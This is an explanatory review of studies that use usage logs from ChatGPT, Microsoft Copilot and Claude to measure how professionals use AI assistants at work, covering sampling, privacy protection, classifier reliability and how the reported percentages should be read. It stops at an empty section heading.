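# How professionals use general-purpose AI assistants at work: evidence from usage logs

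## What usage logs record and how they are read

General-purpose AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, respond to typed requests on almost any subject. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of text. People use them at work for everyday tasks such as shortening an email or finding the error in a spreadsheet formula, and the company behind the assistant keeps a record of these exchanges. For the first two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, outsiders learned little about what those records contained. Most evidence about AI at work during that time came from surveys, which depend on people's memory of what they did. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) described a system at Anthropic that summarises millions of conversations without a person reading them. OpenAI,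 Microsoft and Anthropic have since published analyses of how people use their assistants for work.

### What a log holds and what it leaves out

A usage log records what users typed, what the assistant answered and, in some systems, what users clicked, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. The text comes with some facts about the account, which can be fairly detailed where an employer pays for it. For example, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked activity in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, to the date each organisation adopted it and, for some workers, to a job title.

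Suppose a purchasing manager phones a late supplier several times, then pastes a draft letter into an assistant and asks for a firmer tone. The log holds the draft, the request and the new version, but not the phone calls or whether the manager later sent the letter as it stood, rewrote half of it, or gave up and called again. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this gap in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an analysis of Claude conversations. They could not observe whether users copied code into their own programs, checked facts elsewhere or took an answer only as inspiration. The gap makes even simple categories harder to interpret, because a conversation with one request and one answer looks like complete delegation even if the user reworked the answer heavily in another window.

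It is also hard to tell from the log who is asking. A question about protein intake could come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet, and unless the provider has the user's job title on file, the researcher can judge only from the wording.

Usage logs contain no record of people who never use the assistant. Researchers can use surveys to find these people and ask why they stay away, which is one reason Chatterji and Holtz's team give for still needing surveys. Because logs omit non-users, they provide chat shares but not adoption rates. The chat share is the percentage of logged messages or conversations that fall under one task, and two accountants who use the assistant heavily could raise it by themselves. The adoption rate is the percentage of workers doing a task who use AI for it; if 40 of 100 accountants who write client emails draft them with AI, the adoption rate is 40 per cent.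 Calculating it requires a count of everyone who does the task, including those who use a competitor's assistant or none.

### Drawing the sample and removing identities

Researchers usually draw a sample, strip out identifying details, have a language model label each item, compare some of the labels with human judgement, and publish only totals for groups above a minimum size. Choices at each step can change the final percentages.

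Most of these studies use random samples, but always within limits the researchers set. Handa and colleagues took their main sample of one million conversations from a single week in December 2024, and only from Claude's Free and Pro plans. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the chat assistant that Microsoft sells alongside Word, Excel and Outlook. It excludes educational institutions, any data that European Union residency rules keep separate, and AI features that users trigger inside a document or an inbox rather than in the chat.

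Some teams then filter the sample. Handa and colleagues had a model judge whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task, and kept the ones that passed. The test is loose, since planning a holiday resembles a travel agent's work, and when the team checked, 23 per cent of the conversations that passed were not work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of consumer accounts, covers messages of every kind, so percentages of "all use" in the two studies have different denominators.

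Removing identities matters because people type many things they would not publish. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documents users disclosing identifiable facts about themselves and others in WildChat, a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. One technique is to mark and remove the sensitive words. Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI released for this purpose, labels every fragment of a text in a single pass, using a fixed list of types of private information. Other software can then mask the labeled text.

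Anthropic's system, Clio, relies on summaries instead. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, uses these to group the summaries, and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes titles that could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a 15-person business. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which partly explains why samples in this field are so large.

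### Sorting conversations into kinds of work

Researchers label messages or conversations by instructing a language model, called a classifier, to sort them into categories. The categories can come from the data, as Clio's groups do, or researchers can write them beforehand. Microsoft combined both approaches for its list of user intents, merging categories that a model derived from WildChat with others that its product managers wrote. Such a list suits the product, but comparing it with another company's list requires matching the categories by hand.

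To compare usage with the wider economy, most teams use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its lowest level consists of roughly 19,000 tasks, each written for a particular occupation, such as "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs." The higher levels consist of work activities, which O\*NET defines across occupations. About 2,000 detailed activities are grouped into 332 intermediate ones (such as "Edit written materials or documents"), which are grouped into 41 general ones (such as "Getting Information").

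The choice of level can change which occupation a conversation counts towards. A teacher and an engineer who each ask for help with a clumsy paragraph are both editing written material, and the intermediate level records that activity. At the task level, a classifier must pick one of thousands of tasks, and the closest match may be a technical writer's task, so the conversation counts towards technical writers even though neither user is one. Anthropic's first study used the task level. Microsoft's researchers used the intermediate activities, as did OpenAI's consumer study after them.

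Nobody can paste 19,000 tasks into a prompt and expect a sensible choice, so Handa and colleagues arranged them as a tree with 12 broad branches and 474 smaller ones. For each conversation Claude picked a broad branch, then a smaller one, then a single task. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot, used a more exhaustive procedure:

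1. OpenAI's GPT-4o model summarised what the user was trying to do and, separately, what the assistant did, each in five different wordings.
2. Software ranked all 332 activities by how closely their titles resembled those summaries.
3. GPT-4o went down the ranking 20 activities at a time and answered yes or no for each.

When a conversation matched several activities, each activity received an equal fraction of it. Microsoft's figures separate the user's goal from the assistant's action. If a technician asks why a pump keeps tripping its breaker, the user's goal is to diagnose equipment and the assistant's action is to give technical advice, so the two are counted in different rows of the results.

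O\*NET itself is an imperfect standard for classifying work. It describes American jobs, and it changes too slowly to include work that AI has only just created. Many of its tasks also combine several actions, so it is often hard to say which part of a task is relevant in a given case, as Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues point out in *Where can AI be used?* (2026). A classifier working only from the chat may also put specialised work in a generic category.

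To check the classifier's labels, Tomlinson and colleagues had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the classifier. Raw agreement was well over 90 per cent, but high raw agreement is easy to reach because nearly all of the 332 activities are plainly irrelevant to any one chat. The researchers attribute the moderate kappa to blurred boundaries between activities, and the fact that two people also agreed only moderately supports this explanation.

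In a hand check of 150 conversations, reviewers found Anthropic's labels acceptable in 95.3 per cent of cases for the broad branches and 86 per cent for individual tasks. These scores are much higher, but judging whether a proposed label is acceptable is easier than arriving at the same label independently, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic's classifier is better. Users had also submitted feedback on all 150 conversations, so the sample may not be typical.

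According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers on the consumer study read no user messages, so they tested their classifiers against human labels on WildChat. WildChat is a reasonable substitute, though it has quirks, including many requests for image-generation prompts.

Finally, researchers set minimum group sizes for the results they publish. Handa and colleagues dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Counts and colleagues required every figure to draw on at least five users from five customer organisations. OpenAI's team related ChatGPT messages to people's occupations and education in a "data clean room", a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, as the United Nations University (UNU) explains in *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. These rules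 protect users' privacy but also remove rare uses from the published results, so a task missing from the tables may have had a few dozen users or none. Both Microsoft studies also apply a statistical cut-off, ignoring activities with less than 0.05 per cent of the total, or fewer than 50 conversations in a sample of 100,000.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

A message is one prompt from a user, and a conversation is the whole exchange it belongs to. Suppose a log contains two conversations: in one, a person spends ten messages editing a report, and in the other, someone asks a single question about a tax deadline. Editing then accounts for 91 per cent of messages but 50 per cent of conversations. The share of messages is closer to a measure of how much interaction a task takes up, and the share of conversations is closer to a measure of how often people bring that task to the assistant.

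OpenAI's two studies classify messages. In the consumer study, the classifier also received up to ten preceding messages, because a prompt like "make it shorter" means little alone. The team preferred messages because some people keep one conversation going indefinitely and switch between unrelated subjects in it. Anthropic classifies conversations. Microsoft's enterprise study does both. It labels whole conversations for O\*NET activities, but for user intent it labels only one randomly chosen prompt per conversation, with three others from the same conversation as context.

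Handa and colleagues worried that programmers would inflate the share for computing, since they may open many short conversations while fixing one bug. They recounted by account and found little difference across broad occupational groups, which suggests that heavy users did not distort the results much. The recount ignored the length of conversations, so it does not show what a count by message would have given.

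An activity's share can also fall while the activity grows. If a log contains only information and editing requests, and information requests double while editing requests triple, the share of information requests falls.

### Whose account, and whose choice

People open personal accounts for themselves, whether free or paid, while employers buy and administer employer accounts. Personal accounts contain plenty of professional work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* describes people bringing ChatGPT from their private lives into their jobs. Logs from these accounts therefore mix private and work conversations, and a classifier has to infer from the text which is which. OpenAI's classifier did so without any information about the user's job. Logs from employer accounts require less inference, but they cover only organisations that chose the product.

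Use is voluntary when the worker chooses it, whether on a personal account or on an employer account that the company offers but does not require. When an employer requires use, a high message count may reflect the requirement more than the tool's usefulness. Conversations rarely reveal whether use was required, so researchers need to learn the employer's policy from another source. The large studies of employer accounts pool many organisations, and treating all of that use as voluntary is an assumption.

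The main sets of records differ on most of these points:

| Records | Owner | Accounts | Main period | Item that the classifier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) | OpenAI | Personal | May 2024 to June 2025 | Message |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, including the coding agent Codex (Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) | OpenAI | Employer | January 2024 to March 2026 | Message |
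| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Counts and colleagues) | Microsoft | Employer | February 2026, with a series from June to September 2025 | Conversation, or one prompt from it |
| Bing Copilot (Tomlinson and colleagues) | Microsoft | Free public service | January to September 2024 | Conversation |
| Claude Free and Pro (Handa and colleagues) | Anthropic | Personal | December 2024 to January 2025 | Conversation |

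Narrower records cover hospital staff, physicians, and researchers who use an AI assistant to search the scientific literature. In all five studies in the table, the owner's staff did the analysis, sometimes with university researchers; two academics on the ChatGPT Enterprise study were paid contractors for OpenAI. Outsiders can inspect the published totals and many of the prompts, but they cannot relabel the private conversations to check the results.

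### What a benchmark is

AI developers mostly compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark's designers might write 200 tax questions, attach the documents needed to answer each one, and specify what earns a point. Every model gets the same inputs and is scored by the same rule, so differences in score reflect the models and the software around them. In usage logs, users choose the tasks and decide how much context to provide. There is no answer key, so researchers have to infer success from a rating, a follow-up message or another model's verdict. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that benchmarks evaluate success more thoroughly than their own measures do, but they object that people construct benchmark tasks by hand, so the mix of tasks may differ greatly from what users ask for.

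## Work done from personal ChatGPT accounts

Chatterji and colleagues estimated in their September 2025 consumer study that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by that July. The study gave outsiders their first large-scale view of what people asked ChatGPT for. It uses a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, all from the Free, Plus and Pro plans, though OpenAI's announcement gives a higher total of 1.5 million. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI among their affiliations, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. OpenAI's researchers have updated the findings several times in 2026, again without messages from employer accounts.

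### Work as a share of all messages

Work accounted for about 47 per cent of messages in June 2024 and about 27 per cent a year later. The share fell because non-work use grew faster, but the number of work messages still more than tripled. For every 100 messages that people sent in June 2024, they sent about 584 a year later, of which 160 were for work and 424 were not.

Most of this shift came from people who already used ChatGPT, rather than from newcomers with different habits. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages occurred within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. The work share may also have fallen partly because the sample covers only personal accounts. When an employer buys ChatGPT Enterprise, an employee may move work tasks to the new account and keep personal ones in the old account. OpenAI acknowledges in the documentation for its later public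 data that leaving out enterprise messages probably understates business use.

The classifier must label every message as work or non-work. Its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Messages from an accountant learning a new spreadsheet function on a Sunday could reasonably get either label. The share of messages sent for work also varies by occupation. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts it at 57 per cent for people in computing and mathematics, the highest of any group.

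### Writing, and who produces the first draft

Writing made up about 40 per cent of work messages in June 2025, and 52 per cent among people in management and business. National Review contrasted talk of ChatGPT replacing programmers with the study's finding that only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned computer programming, though that figure includes private use. At work, the wider category of technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis, made up about 10 per cent of messages, twice its share of all messages.

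In about two thirds of writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supply. A typical request is something like "here is my report, tighten the second page".

There are several reasons not to conclude that people write two thirds of their first drafts themselves:

- The figure covers all writing messages, and the proportion at work may differ.
- A log shows that someone pasted a text, but a colleague, a supplier or another AI assistant may have written it.
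- Because the study counts messages, a letter that takes six messages to revise weighs six times as much as one that ChatGPT writes in one go.

The two-thirds figure also looks high. Writing accounts for 28.1 per cent of all messages, including 10.6 per cent for editing and critiquing and 4.5 per cent for translation. Those two categories together make up 54 per cent of writing. The rest of the two-thirds seems to come from a category for arguments and summaries, but OpenAI's instructions to the classifier describe that category as covering topics "not provided" by the user. A stricter estimate of the share of writing that involves text users supply would be a little over half.

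### Asking, doing and expressing

A label such as "writing" does not reveal whether the user wants a finished product or only advice. Chatterji's team therefore had a classifier sort the same messages by intent, using three categories:

- **Asking** means seeking information or advice in order to be better informed or make a better decision. One example in the instructions is "How do I create a budget for this quarter?"
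- **Doing** means requesting output that the model mostly creates, such as an email, a table or a piece of code. A request for the finished budget would fall here.
- **Expressing** covers messages that do neither, such as a greeting or a remark about the weather.

Across all use, 49 per cent of messages were asking, 40 per cent doing and 11 per cent expressing. Among work messages, 56 per cent were doing. Most of these asked ChatGPT to produce or revise text, and such requests made up about 35 per cent of all work messages. Technical help was split evenly between asking and doing, perhaps because a programmer will request code in one message and ask why it fails in the next.

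Across all use, the balance moved towards asking during the study. Asking and doing were about equal in mid-2024, and a year later asking had reached about 52 per cent. The main evidence in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), an August update with figures by country, is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. This supports the earlier finding about work, but it compares two kinds of use in the same period, so it does not show that users in general have moved from asking to doing, as the title suggests.

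Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in jobs that depend on knowledge. Their data on O\*NET work activities give this some support. "Making decisions and solving problems" ranked among the top two activities in every occupational group with enough data to compare, and it ranked first among sales staff, ahead of selling. But these rankings are based on message counts, and the team did not measure the value of any of the answers. The logs therefore can't show whether one good answer about signing a lease is worth more than fifty polished emails.

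### The satisfaction classifier

The researchers used another classifier to judge how well ChatGPT did, based on how users responded to its answers. A follow-up such as "perfect, thanks" suggests a good interaction, and "that's not what I asked for" suggests a bad one. When users leave after the first answer, there is no follow-up to classify, so this method can't distinguish those who were satisfied from those who gave up.

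By mid-2025, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, but only about two to one for technical help and for multimedia, which includes making and analysing images. Requests for information or advice did better than requests to complete a task.

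The satisfaction classifier was poorly validated. Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations. When people labelled the same conversations for satisfaction, they agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.46 for topics), so their labels are not a firm standard for checking a model.

The classifier's mistakes seem unlikely to fall evenly across different kinds of use, so even averages over many messages may mislead. Someone chatting about their day is likely to say thank you, while someone fixing a program may just paste in the next error message. The study also had direct ratings from some users, and *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes it as finding that asking scored higher than doing on both measures. This makes the ranking of asking over doing more credible than the exact ratios for each topic.

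eDiscovery Today interprets the result as a sign that ChatGPT is more consistent at advice than at carrying out tasks. It could also mean that bad advice is harder to notice. Faulty code fails when the user runs it, but outdated advice about pension rules may sound fine for years. Either way, work leans towards the requests that scored lower, since both doing and technical help are more common there. One would expect work messages to have a lower ratio than private ones, although the published ratios cover all use together.

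### How the mix of work changed by late 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular statistics on personal accounts through its data hub, OpenAI Signals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), released on 26 October, added figures for 165 of O\*NET's intermediate work activities in nearly 100 countries. The data run from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 and exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

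Work use has spread across more activities during this period. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that the ten most common activities fell from 56.0 per cent of work messages to 51.1 per cent over a year and a half, on average, across the 74 countries with data for every quarter. This modest change could reflect individual users bringing more varied work to ChatGPT or people with different jobs starting to use it, but we cannot tell which from totals by country.

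In the United States, the largest broad category of work messages in the first quarter of 2026 was making decisions and solving problems, at 21.6 per cent, followed by thinking creatively at 15.6 per cent and recording information at 11.8 per cent. Germany's figure for decisions was similar, at 19.4 per cent. These categories come from O\*NET's list of work activities, while the 40 per cent for writing comes from a list of topics. Each message gets a label from both lists, so the figures don't show that decisions have overtaken writing since 2025.

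Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent of American work messages, as classified by O\*NET category. "Interacting with computers", the category that covers programming, fell from 11.7 to 6.7 per cent in the United States and from 12.7 to 8.4 per cent in Germany. This does not necessarily mean that programmers turned away from AI, because the figures exclude anyone who moved from the ChatGPT website to Codex or a competitor's coding tool.

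OpenAI also adds a random amount to each count before calculating shares, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use the published totals to work out whether they include a particular message. According to OpenAI's documentation for the first version of Signals, which used 100,000 messages a month, one message could appear in at most 21 sets of statistics, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. Removing it would therefore shift the counts, taken together, by at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of that size. Noise on this scale hardly matters for a count of 20,000 messages, but it can noticeably alter a count of 30. This makes figures for rare activities and small countries less reliable, in addition to the usual uncertainty of small samples.

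### Tasks outside the user's occupation

Statistics on work activities do not show who is doing the work. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study from July 2026, Chin and Richmond tried to measure how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that belong to occupations other than their own.

They analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from users in the United States, in eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. The method had four steps:

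1. The researchers took the department or role that people had stated when signing up for ChatGPT Business, a plan that organisations buy by the seat, and linked it to messages from the same people's individual accounts.
2. A model assigned each message to one detailed O\*NET activity, with up to nine earlier messages as context.
3. If the activity resembled work that O\*NET links to most of the occupational groups, the message counted as generic. Writing emails and scheduling meetings are examples.
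4. For the remaining messages, the researchers compared the activity with those of the user's own occupation. A direct link in O\*NET, or a similarity score of at least 0.80 between activity titles, placed the message within the occupation. Everything else counted as cross-occupation.

Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) describes the sample as "business use", but only the job information came from business accounts. Chin and Richmond warn against applying the results to ChatGPT Enterprise, whose users are a separate population.

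Generic work made up 61.5 per cent of messages, tasks within the user's occupation 21.8 per cent, and tasks from other occupations 16.8 per cent. Most headlines used 43.5 per cent, the share of tasks from other occupations when generic work is left out. The 16.8 per cent figure gives a better sense of everyday use, since most messages concern work that almost anyone in an office might do.

The occupations differ widely. Among messages that were not generic, the cross-occupation share was 77 per cent in customer experience, 75 per cent in design and 69 per cent in human resources. Designers drew on other fields more than anyone else, but design tasks made up only 1.7 per cent of messages from people in other occupations. Marketing tasks made up 8.9 per cent and engineering tasks 7.4 per cent. Some specific tasks appeared again and again among people outside the occupation concerned, as these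 examples from Chin and Richmond show:

| Task | Closest occupation | Other groups, out of seven, in which it was among the top three tasks from that occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate financial data | Finance | 7 |
| Troubleshoot computer applications or systems | Engineering | 7 |
| Discuss goods or services with customers | Customer experience | 7 |
| Communicate with government agencies | Legal | 7 |
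| Create marketing materials | Marketing | 5 |

Several of these tasks were surely part of other people's jobs long before ChatGPT. Salespeople, for example, have always calculated discounts and talked to customers about products. O\*NET describes how occupations have historically divided work, so a message can count as cross-occupation even when the user has done that task regularly for years. The results also depend on where the researchers set the similarity threshold and which activities they call generic. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that the boundaries between jobs are "likely already becoming more flexible due to AI". The study is consistent with this, but as Chin and Richmond say, it cannot show how the same people would have divided their work without AI. They also could not observe whether a specialist checked the output.

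Among users with a typical volume of messages, the cross-occupation share was slightly higher in small workspaces, at 18.9 per cent in those with two to five seats and 16.3 per cent in those with more than 100. Someone in a tiny firm may ask ChatGPT to look over a contract because the firm has no lawyer. However, the pattern did not hold among the heaviest users, and jobs in small firms are probably broader to begin with, which could also explain the difference.

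### Which of these tasks recur

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a September follow-up, examines whether workers return to tasks from other occupations and presents such tasks as becoming a regular part of their AI use. The study covers more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026, as the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). Researchers also followed about 6,200 workers over those months. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried made up 13.1 per cent of these workers' AI-assisted activity in April and 25.9 per cent in July.

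That near-doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because the longer researchers watch someone, the more tasks they will have seen that person try. A measure of previously tried tasks therefore tends to rise even if behaviour stays the same. The increase also slowed each month, from 7.4 percentage points between April and May to 1.9 between June and July, as one would expect if part of it came from this accumulation.

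A comparison between workers avoids some of this problem. Workers who used ChatGPT for a particular cross-occupation task in one month had a 23.6 per cent chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4 per cent for similar workers who had not. Habit could explain the gap, but so could the job, since a person who has to prepare invoices in May will probably have to prepare them in June.

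Return rates varied greatly by task. Of the workers who used ChatGPT for client communication for the first time, 54.1 per cent did so again the following month. The rate was 44.2 per cent for advertising or promotional copy and 37.3 per cent for marketing materials, but only 15.0 per cent for explaining financial information to clients and 9.9 per cent for legal research. 财联社 suggests that workers are more cautious where mistakes could have serious consequences. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that most office workers write to clients far more often than they need to look up the law.

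## Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in companies

Employers provide the accounts for Copilot Chat, so its conversations include much less private use than those on personal ChatGPT accounts. Counts and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that 82 to 89 per cent of Copilot Chat use was for work and about 10 per cent was personal. In OpenAI's consumer study, work accounted for 27 per cent of use.

The number of users was growing quickly at the time. In January 2026, Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats among its 450 million commercial subscribers, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Other subscribers used the chat without a paid seat. *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (Microsoft, 2026) reported more than 30 million paid seats by July. The study's main samples date from February, before roughly half of those seats existed.

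### The samples

Counts and colleagues used different samples for different questions:

| What they measured | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | 175,274 prompts | 16 to 22 February 2026 |
| Changes in user intent | 5,342,156 prompts | 1 June to 22 September 2025 |
| Work activities | 105,000 conversations | 14 to 21 February 2026 |
| Work activities in banking, consulting and manufacturing | About 52,000 conversations | One week in February |

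The paper dates the industry sample to February 2025, but this may be a misprint, since the days match those of the 2026 sample. Counts and colleagues describe the 105,000 conversations as global, but this is also uncertain. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) also uses 105,000 samples from one week of February 2026, and its methodology limits them to North America. If both documents use the same sample, the results are weaker evidence about the rest of the world.

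All the samples leave out education, separately held European data and AI features inside a document or inbox. The data include conversations in the chat pane beside a Word document, but not requests for Copilot to summarise an email thread within Outlook. Summaries are therefore probably more common in Copilot as a whole than in these figures.

### Mostly questions and editing

In February 2026, information questions and requests to refine existing content made up almost 60 per cent of prompts. Generating new content, programming and analytical reasoning together made up about 20 per cent. Summaries, planning and meetings together made up about 7 per cent, and small talk and entertainment a little over 2 per cent.

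Editing text was the largest of the narrower categories, at almost a quarter of all prompts. General information questions followed at about 10 per cent, while data analysis, including work on Excel files, made up only 1.5 per cent. The editing figure is one of the more dependable in the study because the separate analysis of work activities gave a similar result, with "Edit written materials or documents" accounting for 22 per cent of what users were trying to do.

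Counts and colleagues conclude that Copilot is becoming an "everyday assistant" for knowledge work. The prompts do cover many everyday tasks, but a sample of prompts can't show how many people use Copilot every day. Microsoft does collect data on frequency, and *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes its five user tiers, in which a "habitual" user is someone who used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. The paper also cites ActivTrak, a company that monitors computer use at work, which found that 82 per cent of AI users keep using AI from one quarter to the next but only 2 per cent reach a stage where it is consistently part of their workflows. Those figures cover AI tools in general, so the figures for Copilot could be quite different.

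### The shift during summer 2025

Between June and September 2025, the share of prompts asking for information fell from 38 to 33 per cent, while the share asking for refinement rose from under 22 to 28.5 per cent. The share asking for new content stayed about the same. The share for programming fell, perhaps because programmers were moving to GitHub Copilot and other assistants built into their coding software, but the researchers could not confirm this.

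The number of information questions would still have risen, despite their smaller share, if total use grew by more than about 15 per cent. The data don't show whether it did, because the researchers sampled about 310,000 conversations each week regardless of how many took place. They acknowledge that the share may have fallen only because other uses grew faster.

Counts and colleagues describe users as "moving beyond chat-as-search" towards using Copilot as a collaborator. This implies that people changed their habits, but the figures could also have changed because new users arrived with different habits. Evidence from an older Microsoft product favours the second explanation. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of the free Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent of conversations,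 and text generation rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent. Individual users changed much less, and Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of the overall shift to newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. Office workers may adapt more than the public did, especially if their employers train them, but Counts and colleagues can't tell because they did not follow individuals.

### The user's goal and the assistant's action

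The analysis of work activities uses a method Tomlinson and colleagues developed for Bing Copilot, which labels the user's goal (such as diagnosing a faulty pump) separately from the assistant's action (such as giving technical advice). The goal and the action can have the same label. For example, both are labeled as editing when a user asks for a spellcheck of a research paper and the assistant corrects a few words.

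Copilot conversations averaged 1.68 activities on the user's side and 3.26 on the assistant's. A single answer about a new tax rule might count as explaining regulations, giving legal advice and providing information to a customer, because O\*NET lists these separately. The higher figure therefore does not mean that Copilot did twice as much work as users asked for. "Provide information to guests, clients, or customers" made up 9 per cent of Copilot's actions but only 1 per cent of users' goals, presumably because the classifier treated the user as the customer.

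The averages for Bing Copilot were higher, at about three and six. Tomlinson and colleagues checked every conversation against all 332 activities. To save computation, Counts and colleagues checked only the 20 most likely. This alone could have lowered their averages, so the difference doesn't mean that office workers bring simpler requests.

O\*NET places "Edit written materials or documents" in the broader category "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". Counts and colleagues rank that category among the top goals of Copilot users, but much of it must consist of editing. Microsoft also reports that 49 per cent of Copilot chats support "cognitive work", such as analysing information and solving problems, and only 17 per cent support producing work. If those groups follow O\*NET's categories, editing could account for more than 40 per cent of the "cognitive work". OpenAI sorted the messages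 in its consumer study into the same 332 activities, so its high figures for decisions may include editing too.

### The applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues wanted to know which occupations could make use of AI, so they combined their measurements into an AI applicability score. For each work activity in an occupation, they multiply four numbers:

- **Coverage** is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 per cent of all activity in the logs, and 0 otherwise.
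- **Completion** is the share of conversations involving the activity in which a classifier judged that the assistant completed the user's task.
- **Scope** is the share of those conversations in which the assistant showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
- **Weight** is the activity's importance within the occupation, based on O\*NET's surveys of workers. The weights for one occupation add up to 1.

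An occupation's score is the sum of these products. The researchers calculate one score for user goals and one for assistant actions, adjusting the assistant score for physical tasks, and usually report the average of the two.

Singulariki's *Edit written materials or documents*, a web page that displays Microsoft's published data, lists Bing Copilot figures of 95.2 per cent for completion and 52.4 per cent for scope. If editing has a weight of 0.4 in a job and is the only activity that meets the coverage threshold, the job's score is 1 × 0.952 × 0.524 × 0.4, or about 0.20.

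Activity share affects the score only by determining whether an activity passes the threshold. An activity with 22 per cent of all use gets the same coverage value as one with 0.06 per cent. This makes the score less sensitive to the habits of one product's users, but a high score is not evidence of heavy use. Because the scores depend strongly on the threshold chosen, Tomlinson and colleagues consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful than the scores themselves.

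On Bing Copilot, the average score was 0.38 for media and communication workers, 0.29 for computer occupations and 0.04 for home health aides and nursing assistants. The scores correlated strongly (0.73) with earlier predictions of where language models would save time, but weakly with wages (0.13). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the scores in its own categories of exposure to AI.

The original data came from the general public, and much of the use was probably unrelated to work. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied repeat users of Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that schooling was the most common purpose in most countries. The figures for editing include students improving their essays as well as press officers improving their statements.

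The Copilot Chat data are a better match for office work. Computer and mathematical jobs scored highest, at 0.64, and most kinds of physical work scored 0.25 or less. Computer occupations scored 0.29 on Bing Copilot, but the difference doesn't show that AI became twice as applicable in two years, because the users, the assistant and the model doing the classification all changed between the studies. The formula may have changed too, since Counts and colleagues give two different cut-offs for scope in their paper.

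### What a verdict of "complete" means

Tomlinson and colleagues had a language model read each conversation and label the user's task as complete, partially complete or not complete. Only tasks labelled complete count towards the completion rate. That label means the assistant appeared, from the text alone, to do what the user wanted. If a sales manager asks for a two-page proposal and gets one with every section filled in, the model will probably label the task complete, even if the price is wrong or the manager ends up writing the proposal from scratch. The label also doesn't measure how much time the user saved.

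Hicke and Tomlinson tested the completion classifier on public WildChat conversations. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed on only 62 per cent of them. The classifier agreed with one on 52 per cent and with the other on 39 per cent. The test sample overrepresented the rarer labels, and the researchers estimate that agreement on ordinary conversations would be 72 and 81 per cent. They also found that "incomplete" often meant the user had no concrete task and had, for example, typed only "Hi". They therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was. That measure would favour editing, since shortening a pasted paragraph is a very concrete task.

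There is some evidence that the classifier measures more than this. Across work activities, completion rates on Bing Copilot correlated at above 0.75 with the share of positive ratings from users. But the classifier's standard seems more lenient than that of users. For editing, it marked 95.2 per cent of tasks as complete, while 71.7 per cent of ratings were positive. Those ratings come from a separate sample of conversations in which users chose to give feedback, which may overrepresent dissatisfied users.

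The scope ratings are even less reliable. Agreement between the model and individual human raters ranged from 0 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comparison with ChatGPT

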